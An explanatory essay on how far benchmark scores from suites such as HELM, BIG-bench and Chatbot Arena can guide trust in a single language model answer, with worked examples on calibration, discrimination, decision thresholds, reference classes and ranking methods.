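# What benchmark scores can and cannot say about a single language model answer

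## From a model's score to one of its answers

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to test language models. Some benchmarks are narrow, such as sets of school arithmetic problems. Others are broader. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with about 16,000 questions across academic subjects, and suites such as HELM and BIG-bench combine many kinds of tests. The public usually sees the results as an aggregate score, a single number that summarises results over many questions, such as 90 percent correct. Developers use these scores to guide their work, and buyers use them to compare products.

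A person using a model, by contrast, has one answer and must decide whether to rely on it. How much the model's score helps depends on how the score was produced and what else the person knows.

It helps to distinguish five levels. The model level concerns how good the system is overall, and the task level concerns how good it is at one kind of work, such as summarising court rulings. An item is a single question or problem in a benchmark. An output is one response to one prompt on one run. A model can answer the same item correctly on one run and incorrectly on another, because most systems choose their words partly at random. A claim is a single statement within an output that can be true or false by itself. For example, a ten-sentence biography may contain nine true claims and a false date of birth. Benchmark scores describe performance at the model and task levels, but a person reading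 an answer has to judge an output or a claim within it.

### How a benchmark score comes about

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, break evaluation into three operations. For a model m and a benchmark Q:

score of m on Q = AGGREGATE of SCORE(m, q) over all items q in SELECT(Q)

SELECT picks the items, SCORE marks the model's response to each, and AGGREGATE turns the marks into one number. If SELECT keeps every item, SCORE gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and AGGREGATE takes the mean, the result is accuracy. Each operation affects what someone can infer from the number about a single answer.

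A benchmark score matters to a user only if it predicts performance on the user's own problems. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) argues that benchmark makers rarely supply evidence that it does. Items within a benchmark are often so similar that models tend to pass or fail them together, a sign that the items are not a random sample of the problems people have. Fodor's wider doubts about what models can do rest on systems from 2024 and before, and many of those doubts have not held up, but the sampling problem does not depend on how good the models are.

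Whether an item is marked correct can depend on the evaluation pipeline. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared the verdicts of HELM's pipeline and its own on the same items. The two agreed closely on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, but disagreed substantially on some other tasks, where one pipeline marked responses correct more often.

Most popular benchmarks mark "I don't know" as wrong, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Accuracy is therefore the share of questions that a model answers correctly, which can differ a lot from the share of its answers that are correct. They gave GPT-5 the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, once plainly and once with a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and withheld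 the answer if they did not. With the safeguard, accuracy fell from 49 to 42 percent, but their results under a one-point penalty for errors imply that wrong answers also fell, from about 44 percent of questions to about 14. When the model did give an answer, it was right about 75 percent of the time, up from 53.

Averaging a model's results into one score discards the record of which items it answered correctly. Every benchmark run produces this item-level data, but *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticizes evaluators for routinely discarding it once they have the average. To show that keeping the data is practical, the paper comes with OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. The lack of item-level data also affects comparisons between benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks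 on a common scale, but has to use average scores because many of them have nothing more detailed available. As a side effect, arbitrarily splitting a benchmark in two doubles its weight in the analysis, even though the answers are the same.

A model's average score can be far from its accuracy on every group of items in a benchmark. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Qwen3:0.6B, a very small model, answered Yes to nearly everything. It was right on 99.7 and 87.8 percent of the two groups of items where Yes was correct, and on 16 and 3 percent of the two where No was correct. Its overall accuracy was 54.8 percent.

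An average score can also stay steady while scores on individual items change. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, looked at data from an experiment that added irrelevant context to benchmark items. Across 32 pairings of model and benchmark, the median net change in score was about 0.7 percentage points, but the median change per item, ignoring direction, was about 6.8 points, because gains on some items cancelled losses on others. A user could not have told from the overall score whether the model had become worse at their question. The 32 pairings share items and related models, so they amount to one dataset and cannot show how common this pattern is.

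### A thousand questions

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. It gets 784 of the 800 questions about common topics right (98 percent), but only 116 of the 200 about rare topics (58 percent).

The numbers are invented, but we have good reason to expect the pattern. Kalai and colleagues studied, in a simplified setting, a model that has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word. They proved that its error rate on arbitrary facts will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appeared exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appeared exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear many times. Later training and web search change the error rates.

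Someone who knows only the total score can do no better than to assign every answer a 0.90 probability of being right (the flat forecast). Someone who can tell common questions from rare ones will assign 0.98 to answers to common questions and 0.58 to answers to rare ones (the grouped forecast).

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster, an example from the statistician Philip Dawid. At minimum, the average forecast should match the share of rainy days. Dawid's stricter requirement is that it rain on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and likewise for every other figure. The flat forecast of 0.90 passes both tests because exactly 90 percent of the answers given that forecast are right. In *Calibration* (2019), a paper on predicting medical risk, Van Calster, McLernon and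 colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration. The highest, which they call a "utopic goal", requires the prediction to match the observed rate for every combination of characteristics a case can have. The flat forecast fails at this level because 58 percent of answers to rare questions are right. The grouped forecast would very likely fail too if its groups were broken down further.

Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1 and a coin toss 0.5. The flat forecast also has 0.5, because it ties on every pair. For the grouped forecast, there are 900 × 100 = 90,000 pairs of one right and one wrong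 answer. It ranks 784 × 84 = 65,856 of them correctly, because the right answer is to a common question and the wrong one to a rare question. Another 22,288 pairs tie and count as 11,144, so the AUROC is (65,856 + 11,144) / 90,000, or about 0.86.

The Brier score responds to calibration and discrimination together. It is the mean squared difference between the prediction and what happened, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Under the flat forecast 900 answers miss by 0.10 and 100 miss by 0.90:

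0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09

Under the grouped forecast the sum is:

0.8 × (0.98 × 0.02) + 0.2 × (0.58 × 0.42) = 0.0644

A Brier score of 0.09 is less impressive than it may look beside the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50 percent. As *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* notes, the scale of the score depends on how common the outcome is. When 90 percent of answers are right, an uninformed forecaster gets 0.09 by always saying 90 percent. *A general mixture loss function to optimize a personalized predictive model* splits the score so that the discrimination part is the "lack of spread" in the predictions, which is zero when every prediction is either 0 or 1. Both forecasts here are calibrated, so the whole improvement of 0.0256 comes from spreading the predictions out.

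A model can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues report a comparison of two formulas for heart disease risk on two million British patients. Their AUROCs were nearly the same, 0.771 and 0.776, but the second formula overestimated risk. At the usual cut-off of 20 percent, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the first. Language models show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), the small model GPT-4.1-nano was right on 93.5 percent of 108 diagnostic questions but stated an average confidence of 78.4 percent. Although it was badly underconfident, its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.876. This AUROC is a rough estimate because only seven answers were wrong.

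### When to accept an answer

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends judging discrimination and calibration separately. It also considers utility, which is whether people make better decisions with the predictions than without them, and which depends on how much harm mistakes cause.

Say that accepting a right answer gains G, accepting a wrong one loses L, and declining counts as zero. If p is the probability that the answer is right, accepting it is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. That is positive exactly when

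p > L / (L + G)

If an error does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 80 percent, and if it does nineteen times as much, the threshold is 95 percent. Kalai and colleagues use the same rule, with G set to 1, in proposing that test makers tell models the penalty for an error. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points correspond to thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 percent. The harm depends on the situation, not on the model. In their examples, making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the load limit of a lift.

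For the thousand questions, the totals in units of G are as follows.

| Policy | L = G (threshold 50%) | L = 4G (threshold 80%) | L = 19G (threshold 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all 1,000 answers | 800 | 500 | −1,000 |
| Accept the 800 common ones only | 768 | 720 | 480 |
| Accept none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 95 percent, a user who knows only the average of 0.90 accepts nothing. Yet the 800 common answers meet the threshold, and accepting them would have gained 480 after subtracting the losses from 16 errors. At 80 percent, the same user accepts everything and loses 220 on the 200 rare answers, which needed checking. At even stakes, the average leads to the right decision. The split between common and rare answers changes a decision only when the threshold lies between 58 and 98 percent. In practice, looking something up after declining an answer takes time, which lowers the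 threshold somewhat.

### Which group does an answer belong to?

The grouped forecast did better because it divided questions in a relevant way, into common and rare. But there are other ways to divide them. The same question may also be about tax law, written in Portuguese, and the twentieth in a long conversation. Each description puts the question in a different reference class, a group of cases used to estimate the probability for a single case. The model may have a different success rate in each class.

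The difficulty predates language models. John Venn observed in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, that any individual thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Hans Reichenbach, who named this the reference class problem, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The problem affects those who define probability as frequency, but Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects versions of the other main interpretations, including those that treat probability as degree of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a degree of belief settles little until one says which objective facts should constrain the belief.

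Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell a standard example. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only 10 of them paid. Ten of the thousand are former Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid. Three are Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is there, and he is both a Canadian and a former scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99 percent if one goes by the whole crowd, 10 percent by the scouts and 33 percent by the Canadians. Nobody can look up the rate for Canadian former scouts, because Alfred is the only one. (The counts happen to settle the matter. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid but only ten people did, so the one man in both groups must be among them. Someone who had only the three percentages could not have worked that out.)

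Reynolds finds a similar ambiguity in benchmark results. A model's success on a set of legal questions fits the descriptions "good at legal reasoning" and "good at legal questions that come with the relevant text" equally well. The two descriptions lead to different expectations when a user asks for something that requires finding current case law.

Reichenbach's rule favours narrow classes, but these often have too little data for a precise estimate. A score of 90 percent on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For 58 percent on the 200 rare questions, the margin is about 7 points. On ten questions about, say, rare childhood diseases, it would be around 30, too wide to guide most decisions. Reynolds gives the example of an invented law firm that will tolerate serious defects in at most 3 percent of the research memos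 its lawyers have reviewed, and that tests 200 requests of each type. With 1 defective memo on termination clauses, the firm can be confident of meeting its limit. When the search results include irrelevant cases, the count is 2 and the upper bound on the defect rate rises to 3.11 percent, so the firm can no longer be confident. For memos on reasonable notice, a different employment question, the count is 18, which clearly exceeds the limit. Pooling the request types would give a more precise estimate, but the pooled rate would not apply to either type.

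Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about anyone who makes predictions for many cases at once. Suppose two forecasting systems both match the observed rates in every class that anyone has examined, yet often disagree with each other. The cases in which one system's probability is clearly higher than the other's form a new reference class, and the observed rate in that class cannot match both systems. The data will therefore refute at least one of them, and its makers can correct it. A company whose model gives millions of answers could use this method. A single answer has no rate to compare a prediction with, and Roth and Tolbert accept that the individual problem remains.

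### The case for the average

The average is still useful. If a person knows only that this model produced an answer, and their questions resemble those in the benchmark, 0.90 is the right place to start. Any other constant forecast c has a worse Brier score, 0.09 + (c − 0.90)². Forecasting 0.99 every time because the prose sounds confident gives a score of 0.098, and forecasting 0.50 every time out of distrust for machines gives 0.25. People are prone to such mistakes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that forecasters focus on the details of the case at hand and neglect how similar cases turned out. Some philosophers, the reliabilists, even hold that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it.

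A very high average also limits how badly a model can do on any sizable group of items. Suppose a model is right on 99.5 percent of items. Even if all its errors fell within one tenth of the items, it would still be right on 95 percent of that tenth. When the stakes are even, the threshold is 50 percent, and the model exceeds it on every group that makes up more than 1 percent of the items. A user with little to lose can then ignore the reference class problem for all but very small classes. At 90 percent accuracy the protection is much weaker, since the model could be wrong on every item in a tenth of the benchmark.

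The bound applies to the benchmark's mix of questions, but users ask different mixes. A specialist who asks the model in the worked example about rare matters four times out of five should expect it to be right 66 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.66).

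## HELM and BIG-bench: broad test suites for whole models

No benchmark's mix of questions will match every user's. A suite that reports separate scores for many kinds of task partly solves this problem, because users can pick the score closest to their own work. Two well-known suites, HELM and BIG-bench, date from 2022. Researchers at Stanford University built HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) to compare the leading models on the same tasks under the same conditions. Several hundred people contributed the 204 tasks in BIG-bench to find out what language models could and could not yet do.

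### The design of HELM

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, listed what people might want from a language model, chose part of the list to test, and stated what they had left out. They call each use of a model, such as summarising news articles in English, a scenario, and define it by its task, domain and language. In practice, a scenario is a list of items, each with an input and one or more reference answers. A metric is an aspect of a model's performance.

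HELM's core is a grid of 16 scenarios and 7 categories of metric. The scenarios cover six tasks, including answering questions, summarising text and detecting toxic comments. The metrics are accuracy, calibration, robustness to changes such as typos, fairness (for example, whether accuracy drops when the input is in another dialect), social bias, toxicity and efficiency. Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 combinations. They also added 26 narrower scenarios on topics such as reasoning, disinformation and copying from copyrighted books, for a total of 42. They tested 30 models from 12 organisations.

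All models received the same prompts, which generally included five solved examples before each item (few-shot prompting). The prompts were worded plainly because the aim was to compare the models, not the skill of the people prompting them. The evaluation took about 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours on graphics processors for the open ones.

Before HELM, the average model had public results on only 17.9 percent of the core scenarios. The original papers on two major models, Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no test in common. HELM raised the share to 96.0 percent, so people could compare most leading models directly for the first time.

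The grid also showed trade-offs that a table of accuracies alone would have hidden. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage, gains in accuracy came with worse calibration, but on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the two improved together. On BBQ, a test for social bias, the only three models that were right more than 40 percent of the time were also the only three whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards common prejudices.

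Liang and colleagues published every prompt and response. This may be the most valuable part of HELM for anyone judging a single answer, because most evaluators throw away such item-level data.

### HELM's own warnings

The same paper gives strong evidence against reading its scores too literally. Changing details of the prompt could move a model's accuracy on the same scenario from about 30 to about 80 percent. Meta's OPT, for instance, scored 79.1 percent on HellaSwag when each candidate ending came in a separate prompt without solved examples. It scored 30.2 percent when the endings were listed together, as in a multiple-choice exam, and the prompt included five solved examples. Guessing would score 25 percent. The best format also differed from model to model, so a standard prompt can favor some models over others.

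Small changes to the questions also affected accuracy. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, a large model from Microsoft and Nvidia had the third-highest accuracy, 72.6 percent. Its accuracy fell to 38.9 percent under HELM's robustness metric, which uses the model's worst result across several altered versions of each input. The drop comes from questions that the model handled well as written but worse in at least one other version. A user with such a question may get a good or a bad answer depending on how they type it.

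The robustness metric is harsh, though. Someone who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would be right half the time, but would get all four versions of the same question right only about 6 percent of the time. OPT's results on toxic comments that mention Black people are close to these, at 51.3 percent on the original comments and 8.8 percent in the worst case. A single typo would lower accuracy for an ordinary user much less than the drop on NarrativeQA suggests.

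These models are long obsolete, and the swings may not be as large today. Liang and colleagues also knew little about which models had already seen the test questions in training, and that exposure could have inflated some scores.

### Why a win rate depends on the competition

HELM's scenarios use different measures, so averaging the raw scores would make little sense. The ranking uses the mean win rate instead:

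mean win rate of model m = average, over all scenarios, of the share of other models that m beats

If a scenario combines several datasets, the comparison uses the model's average score across them. A mean win rate of 0.7 means that, on average, the model beats 70 percent of the other models in a scenario. The number therefore depends on which models are compared.

Suppose there are three models and five scenarios. In three scenarios the order from best to worst is A, B, C, and in the other two it is B, C, A.

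| Model | Win rate when the order is A, B, C (three scenarios) | Win rate when the order is B, C, A (two scenarios) | Mean win rate | Mean win rate without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | – |

B leads with 0.7 to A's 0.6. If C leaves the ranking, A leads with 0.6 to 0.4, although neither A's nor B's answers have changed. B had led because it still beat C in the scenarios where it lost to A.

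In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found such a reversal in HELM. The top two of 37 models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the ranking included Cohere Medium, a low-ranked model. The researchers expect this to happen often, because companies tend to release one model in several sizes. A smaller version that is slightly worse at everything gives the larger one a win in every scenario, while rivals beat the smaller one only in some. In principle, a developer could climb the ranking by submitting many copies of its own model, each with a small deliberate fault.

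Grouping datasets into scenarios can also change the winner. If one model is better on the first two of four datasets and its rival is better on the last two, they tie. But if the organisers merge the first two datasets into one scenario, the rival wins two scenarios out of three. HELM merges 40 datasets into 16 scenarios, and Perlitz and colleagues calculated that counting the datasets separately would cut the chance of two leading models swapping places from 22 to 14 percent.

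To see how much the choice of scenarios mattered, they randomly drew new sets from the existing scenarios a thousand times and recomputed the results. The rankings and the winners changed so much that they concluded that "in the current state of HELM, discussing the top model is pointless". The method assumes, as they acknowledge, that HELM's scenarios are a random sample from a larger pool of equally good ones. This assumption would fail if the 16 scenarios already covered everything of interest.

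The number of questions per scenario mattered far less. With a tenth of the questions, the ranking was nearly the same, and Flash-HELM, a shortened version of HELM by Perlitz and colleagues, reduced the computing needed by a factor of up to 200. This helps people who want to rank models, but a user with one question needs to know where a model fails, and a shortened test removes most of that information. Perlitz and colleagues write that for their purpose "we do not care about, for instance, which example makes the model fail".

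Win rates make sense when people can say only which of two answers they prefer. HELM has a score for each item, so it could report how good a model is in absolute terms. Its pages for individual scenarios do this, and they are more useful to someone judging an answer.

### Running HELM's questions again

HELM's record for a single item shows whether one response was correct, but not whether another response to the same item would be. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* provides some evidence on this. It reports a rerun of 14 of HELM's benchmarks and compares the results for three models that both projects tested. HELM used solved examples and a temperature of 0, which makes a model pick its most likely words. The rerun used no solved examples and a temperature of 1, which lets the wording vary. These settings are closer to how most people use a model.

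The scores on the six multiple-choice benchmarks were mostly close, typically differing by about 7 percentage points. The order of the three models changed on four of the eight benchmarks that required written answers. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 on these four and 0.74 on the other ten. These correlations are rough because a correlation between two rankings of three models can take only a few values.

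Verdicts on individual items mostly matched on GSM8K but differed on the four benchmarks where the order had changed. Each project generated its own responses, so a mismatch can come from the prompt, chance, or the scoring program.

On Dyck, a task about closing brackets in the right order, one Llama model produced no response that the program could score. Some benchmarks kept HELM's limit of 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response. That is enough for a model that imitates solved examples and answers at once, but a model that starts by explaining itself reaches the limit before it answers. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, the prompt required a one-word answer, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 items was a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction and wrote "west" was marked wrong, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

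A model's name can also be misleading. On a task of deciding whether two database entries refer to the same thing, Llama 2 7B scored 85.1 percent in HELM and 17.6 percent in the rerun. HELM tested the base model, which only continues text, while the rerun tested the version trained for chat.

Asking a model a HELM question is in effect another rerun of the test, with the user's own wording and settings. HELM's result on a GSM8K question is a fair guide to the result the user will get, but its result on a bAbI or Dyck question is a poor one, even if the wording is identical.

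### BIG-bench and its harder successors

HELM's designers aimed to cover realistic uses. BIG-bench's contributors covered a wider range, including problems from biology and physics, logic puzzles and tests of social bias. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that 450 authors from 132 institutions wrote the 204 tasks, and that human experts checked the tasks and provided scores for comparison.

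BIG-Bench Hard, the successor to BIG-bench, consists of 23 tasks chosen because no language model had beaten the average human rater on them. Each task also had to have more than 100 examples and simple scoring. The suite includes up to 250 questions from each, 6,511 in total. In one task, the model reads drawing instructions in code and names the shape. In another, it works out whether a logical expression is true, and in a third, it picks out the sarcastic sentence.

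By early 2025 the leading models had near-perfect scores on many of BIG-Bench Hard's 23 tasks, and researchers built BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which replaces each task with a harder one that calls for a similar skill. Models have to make long chains of deductions, keep track of objects and times through long texts, and learn new rules from examples. Inspect Evals' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a ready-to-run version of the test, has 4,520 questions, with 200 for each task except one, which has 120.

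### Two kinds of average

BIG-Bench Extra Hard's official score is a harmonic mean of the accuracies on the 23 tasks. The harmonic mean of n numbers is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and it gives most weight to the lowest numbers. Take a model that scores 90, 90 and 10 percent on three tasks:

arithmetic mean = (90 + 90 + 10) / 3 = 63.3

harmonic mean = 3 / (1/90 + 1/90 + 1/10) = 24.5

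If its developers raise the weakest score from 10 to 20, the arithmetic mean rises to 66.7 and the harmonic mean to 41.5. If they instead raise one of the 90s to 100, the arithmetic mean again rises to 66.7, but the harmonic mean rises only slightly, to 24.8. Developers therefore gain more on the harmonic mean by improving a model's weakest scores. A single score of zero would make the harmonic mean zero, which is presumably why the benchmark uses a slightly adjusted version.

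The arithmetic mean is better for predicting whether a single answer will be right. If someone picks one of the three tasks at random, and then a random question from it, the chance of a right answer is 63.3 percent. The harmonic mean of 24.5 is not a probability, but it shows that the model is weak on at least one task. It doesn't show how many, because a model that scored 24.5 percent on all three would have the same harmonic mean.

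Mixing up the two averages also distorts the picture of progress. In early 2025 the best score on BIG-Bench Extra Hard was 44.8 percent by the harmonic mean and 54.2 percent by plain accuracy over all questions. The highest published score now appears to be 74.4 percent, from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the information page for a downloadable model. The page does not specify which average it uses, but it lists 19.3 percent for the older Gemma 3 27B, which the benchmark's developers had measured at 18.8 percent by plain accuracy and 4.9 percent by the harmonic mean. The 74.4 percent is therefore almost certainly plain accuracy, to be compared with 54.2 percent. The smaller Gemma 4 12B scores 53.0 percent, nearly matching the best model of early 2025.

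Even 74.4 percent understates what models can now do. LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a page that collects published scores, ranks Gemma 4 31B first among only nine entries. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ranked Gemma 4 31B slightly below another model of similar size in its general index. The largest commercial models would very likely score higher than Gemma 4 31B on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), which uses the suite to test whether trained skills carry over to other tasks, still calls the best models' scores modest, but that description is out of date.

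### The same score, different answers

Plain accuracy can also mean different things for different models. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports the accuracy of five open models on BIG-Bench Extra Hard and how often the scoring program failed to find a final answer in the response, which lowers accuracy. The last column is the accuracy divided by the share of responses in which the program found an answer, assuming that all failures were counted as wrong.

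| Model | Accuracy (%) | Harmonic mean (%) | No answer found (%) | Right when an answer was found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9 | 3.1 | 42.9 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 17.2 | 5.5 | 34.9 | 26 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 20.2 | 5.3 | 49.6 | 40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.1 | 4.0 | 58.3 | 46 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Skywork-OR1 have practically the same overall accuracy, but among answers the program could read, Skywork-OR1 was right about twice as often as Llama. GPT-OSS has lower overall accuracy than either but the highest accuracy among readable answers. GPT-OSS and Skywork-OR1 wrote by far the longest responses of the five models, so many of GPT-OSS's may have been cut off before the end. A user can see whether a response contains an answer, so the last column is the relevant one for them.

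The harmonic mean would make things worse here because it places GPT-OSS well below Llama 3.3 70B. None of these figures measures what the models could achieve if they were allowed longer outputs.

The five models also had eight attempts at each problem. Llama 3.1 8B was right 7.9 percent of the time on a single attempt, but it solved 21.0 percent of the problems at least once, so on at least 13 percent of the problems it was right on some attempts and wrong on others. The model's record on one of those problems could not establish whether a particular response to it was right.

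Other evaluators avoid missing answers by not asking the model to write an answer. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, turned BIG-Bench Hard into multiple-choice questions and counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. As Kearns points out, a model tested this way never fails to answer. The score then measures how often the model ranks the correct option highest, whereas a user usually gets a written answer without any list of options.

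The leaderboard rescales each BIG-Bench Hard task so that guessing gets 0 and perfection gets 100, as *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) explains, so its headline figure is not a percentage of right answers either. On a task with two options, a model that is right 70 percent of the time gets (70 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 40 percent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has an official score of 34.89 on this scale, which is far lower than its chance of being right.

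### Does a suite measure what its labels promise?

A high score under the heading "reasoning" suggests that a model will reason well about a new problem. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. If the test doesn't measure reasoning, readers can't rely on the heading to judge which questions the score applies to.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* looked for such problems in the results of 53 models on 48 benchmarks, many of them from HELM. If knowledge and reasoning were distinct abilities and the tests captured them, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test, but often they did not. In an analysis of individual items, one shared ability also predicted results on both kinds of test about as well as separate abilities did. The analysis used item response theory,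 which estimates a model's ability from which items it gets right.

HELM uses BBQ to test for social bias, but accuracy on BBQ may also depend on reasoning ability. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct reply is that the question can't be answered. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. The scoring method also affected the results, as rankings were more alike among tests that used a language model as the judge than among tests of the same concept.

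Kearns examined BIG-Bench Hard with the leaderboard's results for 4,395 models on 19 tasks. The starting point is factor analysis, which psychologists use to study human intelligence. It explains many test scores by a few hidden abilities:

score on a task = weighted sum of hidden abilities + an error specific to the task

When researchers apply the method to language models, one ability tends to dominate. Kearns argues that it is largely a stand-in for the model's size, measured by its number of adjustable values, or parameters. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so researchers who ignore size mistake its effect for a general ability. Computer scientists instead use scaling laws, which predict performance from size. Kearns criticises the version that extracts abilities from benchmark scores for leaving out the error term, so that the quirks of individual tests end up in the estimated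 abilities.

Kearns's alternative combines factor analysis with the scaling-law approach. In this approach, a model's size influences its hidden abilities, and these abilities and an error for each task produce the scores. With this change, the dominant factor disappeared. The combined approach fitted the data better than factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity, and it predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

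All 4,395 models are open models that people submitted to one leaderboard. They share 64 architectures, so many are closely related, and the sample is less impressive than it may sound. Kearns also notes that the analysis cannot establish causation. Still, it gives a good reason not to treat a high score on, say, the formal fallacies task as proof of a special talent for logic, because the model may just be large.

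Both analyses compare models with one another, which limits what they can show about a single answer. Suppose every model scores 40 points lower on tracking shuffled objects than on spotting sarcasm. The models would rank in the same order on both tasks, and a statistician could explain both sets of scores with one shared ability. Yet a user of any of these models should trust its answers about sarcasm far more. The differences between a model's scores on different tasks are therefore worth knowing, even if the suite measures only one ability.

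### The suites today

HELM began with 30 models, and its public data grew to include 142. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the project entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Volunteers maintain the code as time allows. The leaderboards remain online but will receive no new evaluations, so they will not include models released since then. Some tests may stop working as companies withdraw old models or change the interfaces HELM uses to reach them.

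Some of HELM's original scenarios were no longer useful for comparing strong models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* dropped two of the core scenarios, a set of yes-or-no questions and a set of film reviews, because the best model was less than 5 points ahead of the middle-ranked one.

The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped accepting submissions in March 2025, when its creators judged that its tests no longer captured how models were improving. BIG-Bench Hard is still used to test small models. In November 2026, *Don't Train It, Write It* used six of its tasks to evaluate changes to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

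### Using a suite to judge one answer

A model's place at the top of a ranking is weak evidence that a given answer is right. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 beat every other model in the original HELM by a wide margin, giving it a win rate of 1. Its accuracy was 62.0 percent. That would be high enough to accept an answer if an error did as much harm as a right answer did good, but not if it did four times as much.

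A model's accuracy on the scenario closest to the user's task is a better starting point than its overall rank. In HELM, text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model overall, and it did well on most parts of RAFT, a collection of practical sorting tasks. But on the task of deciding which studies belong in a systematic review, it was right only 40.8 percent of the time, while several other models reached 97.5 percent. A medical researcher who chose it for its overall rank would have gotten most of these decisions wrong, and could have avoided this by checking the results for that task.

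What a score means for an ordinary question also depends on how the designers chose the tasks. BIG-Bench Hard and BIG-Bench Extra Hard consist of tasks that researchers picked or wrote because models struggled with them. Gemma 4 31B's score of 74.4 percent is below an 80 percent threshold for accepting answers, so a user who applied that score to everyday questions would reject many answers they should accept. HELM's scenarios are closer to everyday use, but its core scenarios are only in English.

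The suites are most informative about narrow tasks with uniform questions. For example, if a model gets all 250 logical expressions in BIG-Bench Hard right, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on such expressions is below about 1.2 percent. A user with one more such expression could then accept the model's answer unless a wrong answer would do more than about 80 times as much harm as a right one would do good. This holds only if the new expression resembles the 250 in length and form and the user asks much as the testers did.

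## Chatbot Arena: what a preference ranking measures

HELM and BIG-bench need a fixed way to mark each response, but many everyday requests, such as those for a wedding speech or advice about a quarrel with a neighbour, have no answer key. Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, ranks models on such requests by asking users which of two answers they prefer. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

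A visitor to Chatbot Arena writes a prompt and receives answers from two models, labelled only Model A and Model B. The visitor then clicks one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name can't sway the result.

### From votes to ratings

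As *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, explains, a statistical method from 1952 called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. It gives each language model a rating R and assumes that, leaving ties aside,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

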